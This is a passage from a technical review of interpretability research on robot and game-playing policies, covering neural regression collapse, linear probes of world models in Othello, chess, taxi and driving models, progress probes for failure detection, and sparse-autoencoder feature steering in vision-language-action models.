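| Clustered by position relative to the target | 0.360 | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.347 |
| Clustered by the movement the expert caused | 0.378 | 0.769 | 0.488 | 0.351 |

On a real arm, the extra training raised success from 5 to 8 runs out of 10 on a clear table, and from 6 to 9 out of 10 on a table with 11 distracting objects and two paintings. These gains are large, but the clusters may not have caused them. The researchers sorted images into classes using the block's true position, which on the real robot came from a marker glued underneath. The extra training therefore gave the encoder position information that the ordinary policy never received, and this could have helped even without clusters. Training an encoder on the same data to output the position directly would separate the effect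 of the clusters from that of the position information.

For policies that output continuous actions, collapse takes a different form. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks with squared error to imitate three simulated robots and a human driver, and also to estimate people's ages from photographs. If the output has n numbers, the last-layer activations hᵢ shrink onto n directions. The main measure is

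NRC1 = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖h̃ᵢ − proj(h̃ᵢ)‖²,

where h̃ᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length one and proj(h̃ᵢ) is its projection onto the n directions in which the activations vary most. A value of 0.01 means that on average 1 per cent of the squared length lies outside them. A second measure does the same for the directions that the last layer reads, and a third compares that layer's weights with the way the demonstrated actions vary together. All three fell towards zero on every dataset, so for the simulated robots, 256 activations came down to two or three dimensions.

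Andriopoulos and colleagues found this collapse only when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, although a very small penalty was enough. Any part of the activations that the last layer doesn't use has no effect on the action, but producing it requires nonzero weights, so the penalty gradually removes it.

For a driving policy that outputs speed and steering, the collapsed activations form a plane rather than clusters around a few centres, with gentle braking between cruising and hard braking. The plane still groups scenes by action. If the policy fits its demonstrations closely, a pedestrian and a red light that call for the same speed and steering end up at nearly the same point, and the last layer no longer distinguishes them. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same structure in layers below the last one, so the distinction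 may be lost earlier in the network.

Whether such compression helps in new situations is less clear than the block-pushing results suggest. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) argues that in regression with several outputs, collapse tends to hinder generalisation, because the activations can end up with fewer degrees of freedom than the targets. For example, a driving policy could not vary speed and steering independently if its activations had shrunk from a plane to a curve. This need not contradict the results of Qi and colleagues, who encouraged the vision encoder to form clusters by position and then trained the whole policy further. The network could restore distinctions within a cluster during that training, but if the last layer loses a degree of freedom, there is no later layer to restore it.

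## Reading the state of the world from a policy's activations

A driving policy's last layer may retain little more than speed and steering, but its earlier layers could contain other information, such as the distance to the car in front. A policy that works out variables like this and acts on them may behave sensibly in scenes that, as a whole, resemble no demonstration. Researchers look for such variables by probing. They choose a quantity whose true value they know and try to calculate it from the network's activations. The method became popular in studies of language networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how these studies tested whether properties such as grammatical category or sentence length could be calculated from a layer's activations.

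### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether one layer of a reaching policy contains the position of the cup.

1. Run the policy on recorded episodes. At each moment, save the layer's activations z and the cup's true position y.
2. Set some episodes aside. On the others, find the weights w and the constant b for which ŷ = wᵀz + b has the smallest squared error. The policy's own weights don't change.
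3. Measure the error on the episodes set aside. These must be whole episodes, because neighbouring frames of the same episode are almost identical.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to the raw observations, or to the activations of the same network before training, and compare the errors.

To predict a category, such as which piece is on a chess square, the probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible category and converts the sums into probabilities.

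The fourth step matters because even a network with random weights preserves much of its input in scrambled form, and a probe can often recover some of it. Only the probe's improvement over this random-weight baseline is due to training.

A control task helps check whether the probe is learning the labelling itself rather than reading it from the activations. Suppose the cup always stands on one of 20 marked squares, in four rows of five, and the probe has to name the row. For the control task, the researcher randomly assigns one of four labels to each square and keeps the same labels for the held-out episodes. If the probe gets 98 per cent of the rows right but only 40 per cent of the random labels, the activations are organised in a way that makes rows easier to read than arbitrary groups of squares. If it gets 98 per cent of both, the activations may only identify the square, with the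 probe learning which squares belong to each row. A policy with a separate unit for each square would give the second result, since a weighted sum of such units can reproduce any labelling.

A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, which the next layer could extract with a weighted sum. It doesn't show that the policy uses the information. For example, a VLA's activations can reveal its instruction even when the instruction doesn't guide its actions. To test whether the policy uses the information, researchers edit the activations until the probe's output changes, then check whether the action changes to match. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

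### Games in which the true board is known

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on records of chess games, because the rules determine the exact state of the board after every move. A model that predicts the next move from the earlier ones is a behaviour-cloned policy for chess. Its input is only the moves, so if its activations represent the board state, it must have computed that state from the moves.

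Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many discs, so a disc's colour may depend on much of the game so far. The model received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about which tiles are neighbours. Its top prediction was illegal in 93.29 per cent of cases before training and 0.01 per cent after.

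Memorising whole games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent. But different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may still have included some of the test boards.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each tile was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, while probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Their table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer.

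| Method | Tiles classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common state of each tile at that move (no network) | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference between the two linear probes. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then the product m·p, with +1 for black. For any weighted sum f = αm + βp + γ,

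f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) = f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1) = 2γ,

but the product makes the first pair add up to 2 and the second to −2. No weighted sum of m and p can therefore give the colour. A probe can still recognise the empty tiles, which are about 53 per cent of the total in Li's data, and guess the colour of the rest. It would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the 75 per cent in the table.

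Linear probes on the untrained network classified about 73 per cent of tiles correctly for Li and colleagues but at most 37 per cent for Nanda and colleagues, which is worse than always answering "empty". The higher figure is the fairer baseline, and the trained network clearly beats it. The result also holds for other kinds of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching activations to the board without supervision. The models had also learned similar board features.

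### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed a single tile on that board while keeping the input list of moves the same. They adjusted the activations step by step in the direction that shifted the probe's output towards the new tile, starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit in each later one. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted both the illegal moves among these and the legal moves missing from them, so one wrong move counts as two errors.

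Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a single addition,

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the list of activations, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that tile, and α sets the size of the change.

| Edit | Errors if the network ignored the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: change a tile, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: change a tile, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
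| Nanda: flip a disc by addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: erase a disc by addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 errors is about one wrong move in 20 test cases. The second row is the best evidence of how the network handles new situations. No legal game leads to these boards, so the network cannot have stored any of them as examples, but it predicted their legal moves almost perfectly.

Random legal games are an unusually clean source of demonstrations. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) instead used 16 million chess games between people on the internet. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, learned to predict the game record character by character, and 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none still matched a game in the training data.

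Karvonen's probes chose among 13 possibilities for each square (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour). They were right for 99.6 per cent of squares, against 74.7 per cent with an untrained network. The baseline is high partly because at least half of a chessboard is always empty. Karvonen then found the piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. The share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece was 40.5 per cent before the edit and 92 per cent after it. As a side effect, the edit made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the model's activations.

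The chess model had also learned something about the skill of the players it imitated. A linear probe on its activations could tell games by weaker players (rated below 1550) from games by stronger ones (above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for the untrained network. Karvonen computed the average difference between the activations in strong and weak games and added it to the model's activations while it played the chess program Stockfish at Stockfish's lowest level.

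| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% won | 72.3% won | 11.9% won |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% won | 43.2% won | 5.9% won |

Random opening moves take the model into positions that people rarely reach, and it plays much worse there. This may be partly because, as Karvonen suggests, such moves look like a weak player's, so the model predicts that weak moves will follow. The edit recovered about half of the lost wins, so the model could play better in these positions than it had.

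### Local rules beside the board

The edits show that the decoded board affects the moves, but not how the network computes the moves from the board. It might apply the rules of Othello to the whole board, or it might use hundreds of local rules, such as "this corner is legal if the next tile is yours and the one after it is mine". If local rules take the tiles as inputs, editing a tile changes their output too.

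Nanda and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts. They compared the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's move predictions were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Nearly full boards may allow simpler methods, since most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves. Edits still worked in end games, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

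*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for the board state succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. A single layer cannot replay a game move by move, so the network must get much of the board from simpler regularities in the list of moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites 2024 work by jylin04 and colleagues, which found that Othello-GPT's model of the board is fragmented, and warns that probes can make such a model look sounder than it is.

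A probe with high accuracy per tile can still get many boards wrong. If it reads each tile correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads all 64 correctly only about 77 per cent of the time (0.996⁶⁴). The errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but one wrong tile can make a later move illegal.

### Valid turns on an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that valid next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, whatever the board looks like, makes a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states.

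Their own tests check more than the next turn. Going round a city block by "east, north" or "north, east" leads to the same corner, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes after both. If it doesn't, it makes a compression error. Two different corners may both allow a turn to the north, but "north, north, west" may be possible from only one of them. A model that misses such differences makes a distinction error.

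To score the errors, write L(q) for all the continuations that are valid from state q, and Lᵐ(s) for those that the model accepts after a sequence s. The boundary B(q₁, q₂) contains the continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, and that first differ at their last step. Bᵐ(s₁, s₂) is the model's version of the same set. Then

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bᵐ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bᵐ(s₁, s₂)|.

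Recall is the share of real differences between two states that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences it produces that are real. The random Connect-4 player treats all boards alike, so its recall is zero. When two sequences lead to the same state, there are no real differences, and precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise.

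Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turns were valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and probes suggested that their activations encoded the taxi's current location. But they did badly on the new tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The researchers found similar incoherence in models of Othello and of logic puzzles.

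A detour resembles the errors that carry a cloned policy off its recorded path. When a model is trained only on shortest routes, its data contains no trips that go the wrong way and recover, so after a detour the route taken is unfamiliar even if the current location is familiar. This wouldn't affect a policy that chose each turn from only its location and destination. The failure therefore suggests that these models also depend on the route they took, even though a probe can read their current location.

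The coherence scores depend on a threshold. Language models give every continuation some probability, so the researcher has to decide how small a probability counts as a rejection. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises this dependence and proposes testing models with adversarial sequences instead. The breakdown under detours doesn't depend on the threshold in the same way, because it is measured by whether a route reaches its destination.

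*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes another test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained model learns from new data. The researcher repeatedly fits the model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model, then compares how the fitted models extrapolate. For a reaching policy, one might label ten images with numbers that depend only on the cup's position and fine-tune the network on them. If the network organises scenes by cup position, it should then give matching outputs for other images where the cup is in the same place, whatever the tablecloth looks like. This test could reveal that the network gives the tablecloth more weight when it generalises, even if an ordinary probe can find the cup's position.

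### Other cars in a driving policy

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed policies that must predict what other drivers will do. They compared a behaviour-cloned policy, a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, and SMART, an imitation-trained model that predicts the paths of many vehicles. After filtering, they had about 90,000 recorded nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

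They divided the area around the car into an 8-by-8 grid of cells 12.5 metres wide and trained linear probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. One set of probes predicted the positions of other vehicles, and another predicted the position of the policy's own car, which indicates its plan. They measured the probes by F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions for a cell that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects. Averaging this score over cells gives rare positions as much weight as common ones. The baseline was a probe on the raw input, which already includes information about the other vehicles.

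| Cloned policy trained on 80,000 scenes | Gain over raw input, 1 second ahead | Gain, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle's position | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| The policy's own position | 0.170 | 0.180 |

The probes' F1 scores for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while those for the policy's own position exceeded 0.50. Adding training scenes improved the scores for other vehicles up to about 10,000 scenes, but not beyond that. The gains were larger for vehicles driving straight than for turning ones. As in the first Othello experiments, though, a linear probe's low score doesn't rule out that the information is present in another form. For instance, the policy might represent whether a car is approaching without representing which grid cell it will enter.

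The timing of the signal before collisions is more worrying. Jeon and colleagues compared the probes' predictions shortly before a crash with the average over whole episodes. In the cloned policy, the signal around the car was weak and diffuse two to four seconds before the crash, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in one second. The policy trained in the simulator showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a firm comparison.

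To link these errors to the plan, Jeon and colleagues edited the policy's internal prediction of another vehicle's movement. They added the probe's direction for a chosen future position to that vehicle's early-layer activations, ran the rest of the network, and used the second probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some scenes they chose a position in the car's path, and in others they chose one that corrected a mistaken prediction.

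| Policy | Plan adapted to the changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

So predictions about other vehicles affect the plan, but not reliably. The cloned policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up. The evidence is also less direct than in the games, because a probe measured the outcome and nobody ran the edited policy to see whether it avoided the crash. Jeon and colleagues show examples in which random edits left the plan unchanged or made it zigzag, but they give no success rate for random edits.

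In another test, which needed no probe, they removed all the other vehicles from a scene, and the policies left the road more often. Empty roads are rare in the recordings. A policy that treated other vehicles only as obstacles would have improved, so these policies must have been using them for something else, perhaps as a sign of where the road goes or as part of what makes a scene familiar.

### Progress through a robot's task

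Probes on VLAs have found the gripper's position, the state of objects and the phase of a task in the activations, according to Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*. They looked for a more abstract quantity in π0.5, a large VLA, namely how much of the task remains. If a successful demonstration lasts T steps, they label step t with

ζ = 1 − t/T,

which falls from 1 to 0, and fit a linear probe to predict ζ from the activations at a single moment. When the robot runs, they compare the reading ζ̂ with the value expected from the average length μ of successful demonstrations:

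s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ).

The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, the expected fraction of the task remaining at step 120 is 0.4. A robot that has dropped the cup may still appear to have 70 per cent of the task left, which gives s = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probe to 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 new runs, half of them failures. They also fitted probes to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, and to Robometer, a separate model that judges a robot's progress from video. R² is the share of the variation in ζ that the probe accounts for on successful runs. AUROC is the chance that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

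| Source of the activations | R² for progress | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer | 0.63 | 0.61 |

PaliGemma serves as a baseline here, like the untrained network in the Othello experiments. It was never trained to control a robot, yet a probe can read most of the progress signal from it, presumably because an image of the scene shows how much of the task is done. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute π0.5's improvement over PaliGemma to learning from actions. That may be right, but π0.5 had also been fine-tuned on images of these tasks, and PaliGemma had not. The fine-tuned Robometer was also trained on these images, but it differs from π0.5 in many other ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of learning from actions.

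The alarm score also depends on elapsed time. A probe that always returned 0.5 would give s = t/μ − 0.5, which rises with time, so any failed run that continued until it timed out would get a high score for its length alone. Elapsed time can't be the whole explanation, since the probe on the original Robometer used the same time term and reached only 0.61. A constant probe would still be a useful baseline.

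The probe generalised well across tasks. When Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted it to three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three, its AUROC was 0.900, against 0.909 in their main comparison on all six. This suggests that π0.5 represents progress along roughly the same direction in its activations for different tasks, which it wouldn't necessarily do if it had memorised each task separately. But the policy had trained on all six tasks, so the result isn't evidence about how it behaves in new ones.

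Results on a real robot arm were more mixed. The probe's AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Oddly, the coffee-bean score rose to 0.84 when the probe had not trained on that task. With only 20 runs per task, these numbers are probably unstable. The probe's reported average is 0.78, but its six listed scores average 0.72. The reported average for a rival method that flags unusual activations is 0.69, but its listed scores average 0.76.

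Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't edit the progress signal, so we don't know whether π0.5 uses it. In many failed runs, the activations contained enough information to detect the failure while the robot continued to fail.

### Are state variables an alternative to exemplars?

A policy can represent state variables and still be an exemplar policy, because an exemplar policy needs some measure of distance between situations, and state variables can supply it. The retrieval policy GPI, for example, finds the nearest demonstration by comparing the positions of blocks. A probe would read the blocks' positions from the input to such a comparison, even though the policy was following stored demonstrations.

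A probe can find a state variable even in a layer that only compares the current state with stored exemplars. Suppose a layer has 21 units, one for each stored cup position from 0 to 10 cm in steps of half a centimetre. Each unit's activation is exp(−0.5·d), where d is the distance in centimetres between the new cup and the stored one. A linear probe on this layer (with b = 0) can read the position exactly at all 21 stored points and to within 0.08 cm everywhere between them. By the usual standard, the layer contains the cup's position. But for a cup at 15 cm, every activation is only 8 per cent of its value for a cup at 10 cm, and the probe reads 0.8 cm. If the layer had a unit proportional to the position, the same kind of probe would read 15 cm. As with the earlier cup policies, we can tell the two layers apart only by using episodes outside the training range.

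By this standard, the Othello edits are the best evidence that a policy uses variables without comparing whole situations, because the network handled boards that no game could have produced. The edits don't rule out that the network stores patterns covering a few tiles at a time. The taxi models are closer to a memory of routes, because they treated the same place differently depending on how they had reached it. The evidence from driving and robot policies fits either account.

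Editing a reaching policy's activations could show whether and how it uses the cup position that a probe finds. Suppose the cups are again at 0, 2 and 10 cm, and an experimenter leaves the real cup at 2 cm but changes the activations until the probe reads 5 cm. If the hand goes to 2 cm whether the probe reads 5 or 10, the policy isn't using that variable. If the hand goes to 5 cm when the probe reads 5, the policy applies a rule to the variable, or at least interpolates. If the hand stays at 2 cm for a reading of 5 but jumps to 10 cm as the reading passes 6, the policy uses the variable to choose among stored movements. The driving edits came closest to this test, but their grid cells, at 12.5 metres wide, are too coarse to distinguish a new path from a remembered one.

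## Finding features in a policy and steering with them

A researcher who fits a probe must choose in advance what to look for, such as the position of the cup, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from a policy's activations alone. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researcher then looks at the episodes in which a feature is active, guesses what it stands for, and tests the guess by changing the feature while the policy runs. If some features are active in only one demonstration and others in every grasp, they may help show what the policy has stored.

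### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network can represent more quantities than it has units if each quantity has its own direction across many units. A single unit then takes part in several quantities, which makes its activation hard to interpret. An SAE tries to recover the directions. Let x be the activations of one layer at one moment. Leaving out a step that rescales x, the design that Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, use is

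z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x))

x̂ = W_dec z.

The encoder W_enc gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder W_dec contains one direction per feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's score. Training lowers the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An extra term in the loss trains features that have stopped firing to reconstruct some of the remaining error, so that fewer features stay unused. *Llama Scope* (2024) explains that older SAEs use a penalty that encourages fewer active features instead of a fixed k.

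The choice of k affects which activations an SAE can reconstruct accurately. For example, an SAE for a layer with two units might have three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). For the activations (−1.2, −1.6), the scores are −1.2, −1.6 and 2. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8), which equals the original activations. For the activations (3, 2), the scores are 3, 2 and −3.4. With k = 1, the decoder returns (3, 0), a squared error of 4, while k = 2 gives a perfect reconstruction.

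### Features of one demonstration and features of many

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of π0.5 and of OpenVLA, a VLA that outputs actions as a series of tokens. For each layer of PaliGemma, the vision-language part of π0.5, the SAE had 2,048 features and k was 100. They first averaged the activations over all the image patches and words at each moment, then computed four measures for every feature:

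- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature fires at least once;
- onset count o, how often it switches on in an episode where it fires;
- relative run length r, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode;
- magnitude a, its average peak score in those episodes.

In a 200-step episode, a feature active during steps 40–49 and 120–129 has two onsets and a relative run length of 0.05. A feature active from step 1 to step 190 has one onset and a relative run length of 0.95. The short bursts could mark a grasp and a release, whereas the long activation looks more like recognition of the scene.

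To label features by hand, Swann and colleagues compared each one's activity in a random episode with the camera images, then looked at the episodes in which it peaked highest. They called a feature general if its bursts of activity matched the same kind of event across these episodes, and memorised if it stayed active and its top episodes came from at most two scenes. They left out unclear cases. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the four measures using 30 labelled features, then used it to label the rest.

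The datasets were LIBERO and DROID, a large collection of demonstrations by real robot arms in varied surroundings.

| Policy and data | Tasks in the data analysed | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one part of LIBERO | 10 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Most of the general features correspond to phases of manipulation. In the LIBERO policy, one feature fires at each grasp and each placement, so it fires twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. Another fires while the arm carries an object and strengthens as the arm nears the goal. In the DROID policy, a feature for pinching thin objects, such as plate edges, fires at about half strength for cans and blocks.

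Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data favour general features. They also found that coverage fell and run lengths rose as fine-tuning of the DROID policy continued. Knowledge insulation, a method that protects the vision-language part from damage during fine-tuning, reversed both trends. The effect is small. The classifier's median probability of "general" was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 90,000, and 0.206 with knowledge insulation.

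### What the shares measure

The classifier for LIBERO computes

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Consider a feature that fires exactly once in every episode, whatever the task. Since o = 1 and c = 1, the sum is −0.51 before the last two terms, so unless the feature has an unusually high peak, the classifier labels it memorised. Swann and colleagues found such a case, a feature for the arm's starting pose that fires early in 73 per cent of LIBERO episodes. In DROID, a feature for grasping lids fires for metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes, but lids are too rare for it to count as general. The true share of general features is therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

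Comparing the datasets has a further problem, because each has its own classifier. A feature with o = 1.5, c = 0.5, a = 0.1 and r = 0.1 gets a probability of 0.39 under the LIBERO classifier and 0.61 under the DROID one. This gap is partly justified, because firing in half of a varied dataset is more impressive than firing in half of a uniform one. But part of the difference between 97.4 and 89.2 per cent may come from the classifiers.

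General features can also make up a larger share of the active features than of all features. In layer 5 of the LIBERO policy, only 32 of 2,044 features are general, but at most 100 features fire at once. If all 32 fired together, they would make up about a third of the active features. The totals also include the last PaliGemma layer, which cannot affect the robot. Steering that layer did not move the arm at all. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because π0.5 discards the layer's final output.

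A memorised feature may only identify a scene rather than store a demonstration. LIBERO has only about 20 scenes, and frames from the same episode look alike, so an SAE can reduce its error by giving each scene a few features. Those features would show that the activations distinguish the scenes, which might be true of any network that processes images. To show recall, one would have to find that the feature also makes the policy reproduce the recorded movement. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* reports that a policy that averages the actions from a few similar recorded moments succeeds about 90 per cent of the time on LIBERO, so recall would still be enough for much of the benchmark.

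Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) obtained a very different share for π0.5 in *Beyond Task Success*. They compared three VLAs with four world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They sorted SAE features into memorised, reactive (about the present) and predictive (about what comes next). The table gives the shares for features of the current camera view, alongside results from LIBERO. The last column shows how far the policy moved objects it should have left alone.

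| Policy | Memorised | Predictive | Success | Shift of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.4% | 0.8% | 66.9% | 0.225 |
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 1.2% | 96.6% | 0.211 |
| X-VLA | 99.4% | 0.3% | 95.8% | 0.220 |
| Cosmos (world-action) | 83.7% | 2.7% | 98.0% | 0.011 |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 10.3% | 17.0% | 98.0% | 0.157 |
| FastWAM (world-action) | 25.2% | 4.0% | 95.3% | 0.212 |
| VLA-JEPA (world-action) | 76.0% | 13.2% | 97.1% | 0.030 |

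The world-action models have more predictive features than the VLAs. LingBot-VA, which generates future images before it chooses an action, has the most, though it ran only the ten long tasks. Mai and colleagues suggest that such features help explain why these models handle objects more cleanly, but they call the evidence associative and the labels weak. The results support their suggestion only loosely. Cosmos disturbs other objects least although it has few predictive features, and LingBot-VA disturbs them more than Cosmos or VLA-JEPA does. The share of memorised features doesn't track success either, since X-VLA succeeds almost as often as LingBot-VA even though nearly all its features count as memorised.

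### Turning a feature up

Labels based only on when a feature fires are guesses, so Swann and colleagues tested two of them by steering. They added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activations from the tenth step of a simulated LIBERO episode until its end, much as Nanda and colleagues had added multiples of directions to Othello-GPT's activations. One feature normally fires when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. With this feature turned up, the arm approached the object in each of three tasks and hovered over it without picking it up. Turning up the carrying feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, and in one task it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

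Both results fit the labels, and each feature had the same effect in several tasks, so neither feature simply replays one demonstration. But the evidence consists of example runs in familiar tasks. Swann and colleagues also report that many clearly labelled features had little or unpredictable effect on the robot. Turning up memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to bring back a recorded behaviour.

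Steering can also start from words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used single neurons in the feed-forward layers of a VLA. Such a layer's output is a sum

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

in which neuron i contributes a fixed list of numbers wᵢ, scaled by its activation fᵢ(x). Each wᵢ can also be read as a set of scores for the words and other tokens in the model's vocabulary. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons whose highest-scoring tokens had to do with "slow" or "fast", and clamped their activations to a constant α while the policy ran. In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.7 per cent further per setting on average with the fast group than with the slow one.

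They fine-tuned π0-FAST, a token-based version of π0, on two tasks with a real arm. The demonstrators carried a toy penguin at different heights and a toy seal at different speeds, and the instructions didn't mention these differences. Over ten runs per setting, steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while steering with the "high" neurons or random neurons changed little. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions while the researchers recorded what each edited policy would have done next. Steering with the "slow" neurons had an effect on those recorded actions, but steering with the "fast" neurons did not.

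The choice of neurons relied only on vocabulary, so the results suggest that something from the model's language training still influences its movements. They don't show that the policy has a variable for height, because the demonstrations included low paths and the edit may have made the policy favour those. A path lower than any demonstrated one would be better evidence for a variable.

### Switching a feature off

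Jin and colleagues used events in the robot's movement to find features. They reduced each recorded path of the robot's hand to a few keyframes, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the path, and grouped similar keyframes within a task. They then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events, for example with a brief spike or a lasting step. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activity and picked some at random.

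To test a feature, they multiplied its score zᵢ by a factor α and added only the resulting change to the activations:

x′ = x + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. Setting α = 0 switches the feature off. Unlike a constant addition, this edit does nothing when the feature is silent. It also preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. That matters because even an accurate reconstruction can break a policy when it replaces the activations, as Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also found.

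The table shows success on LIBERO when they switched off one feature at a time, averaged over the top few features in each ranking.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Changes at events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
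| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

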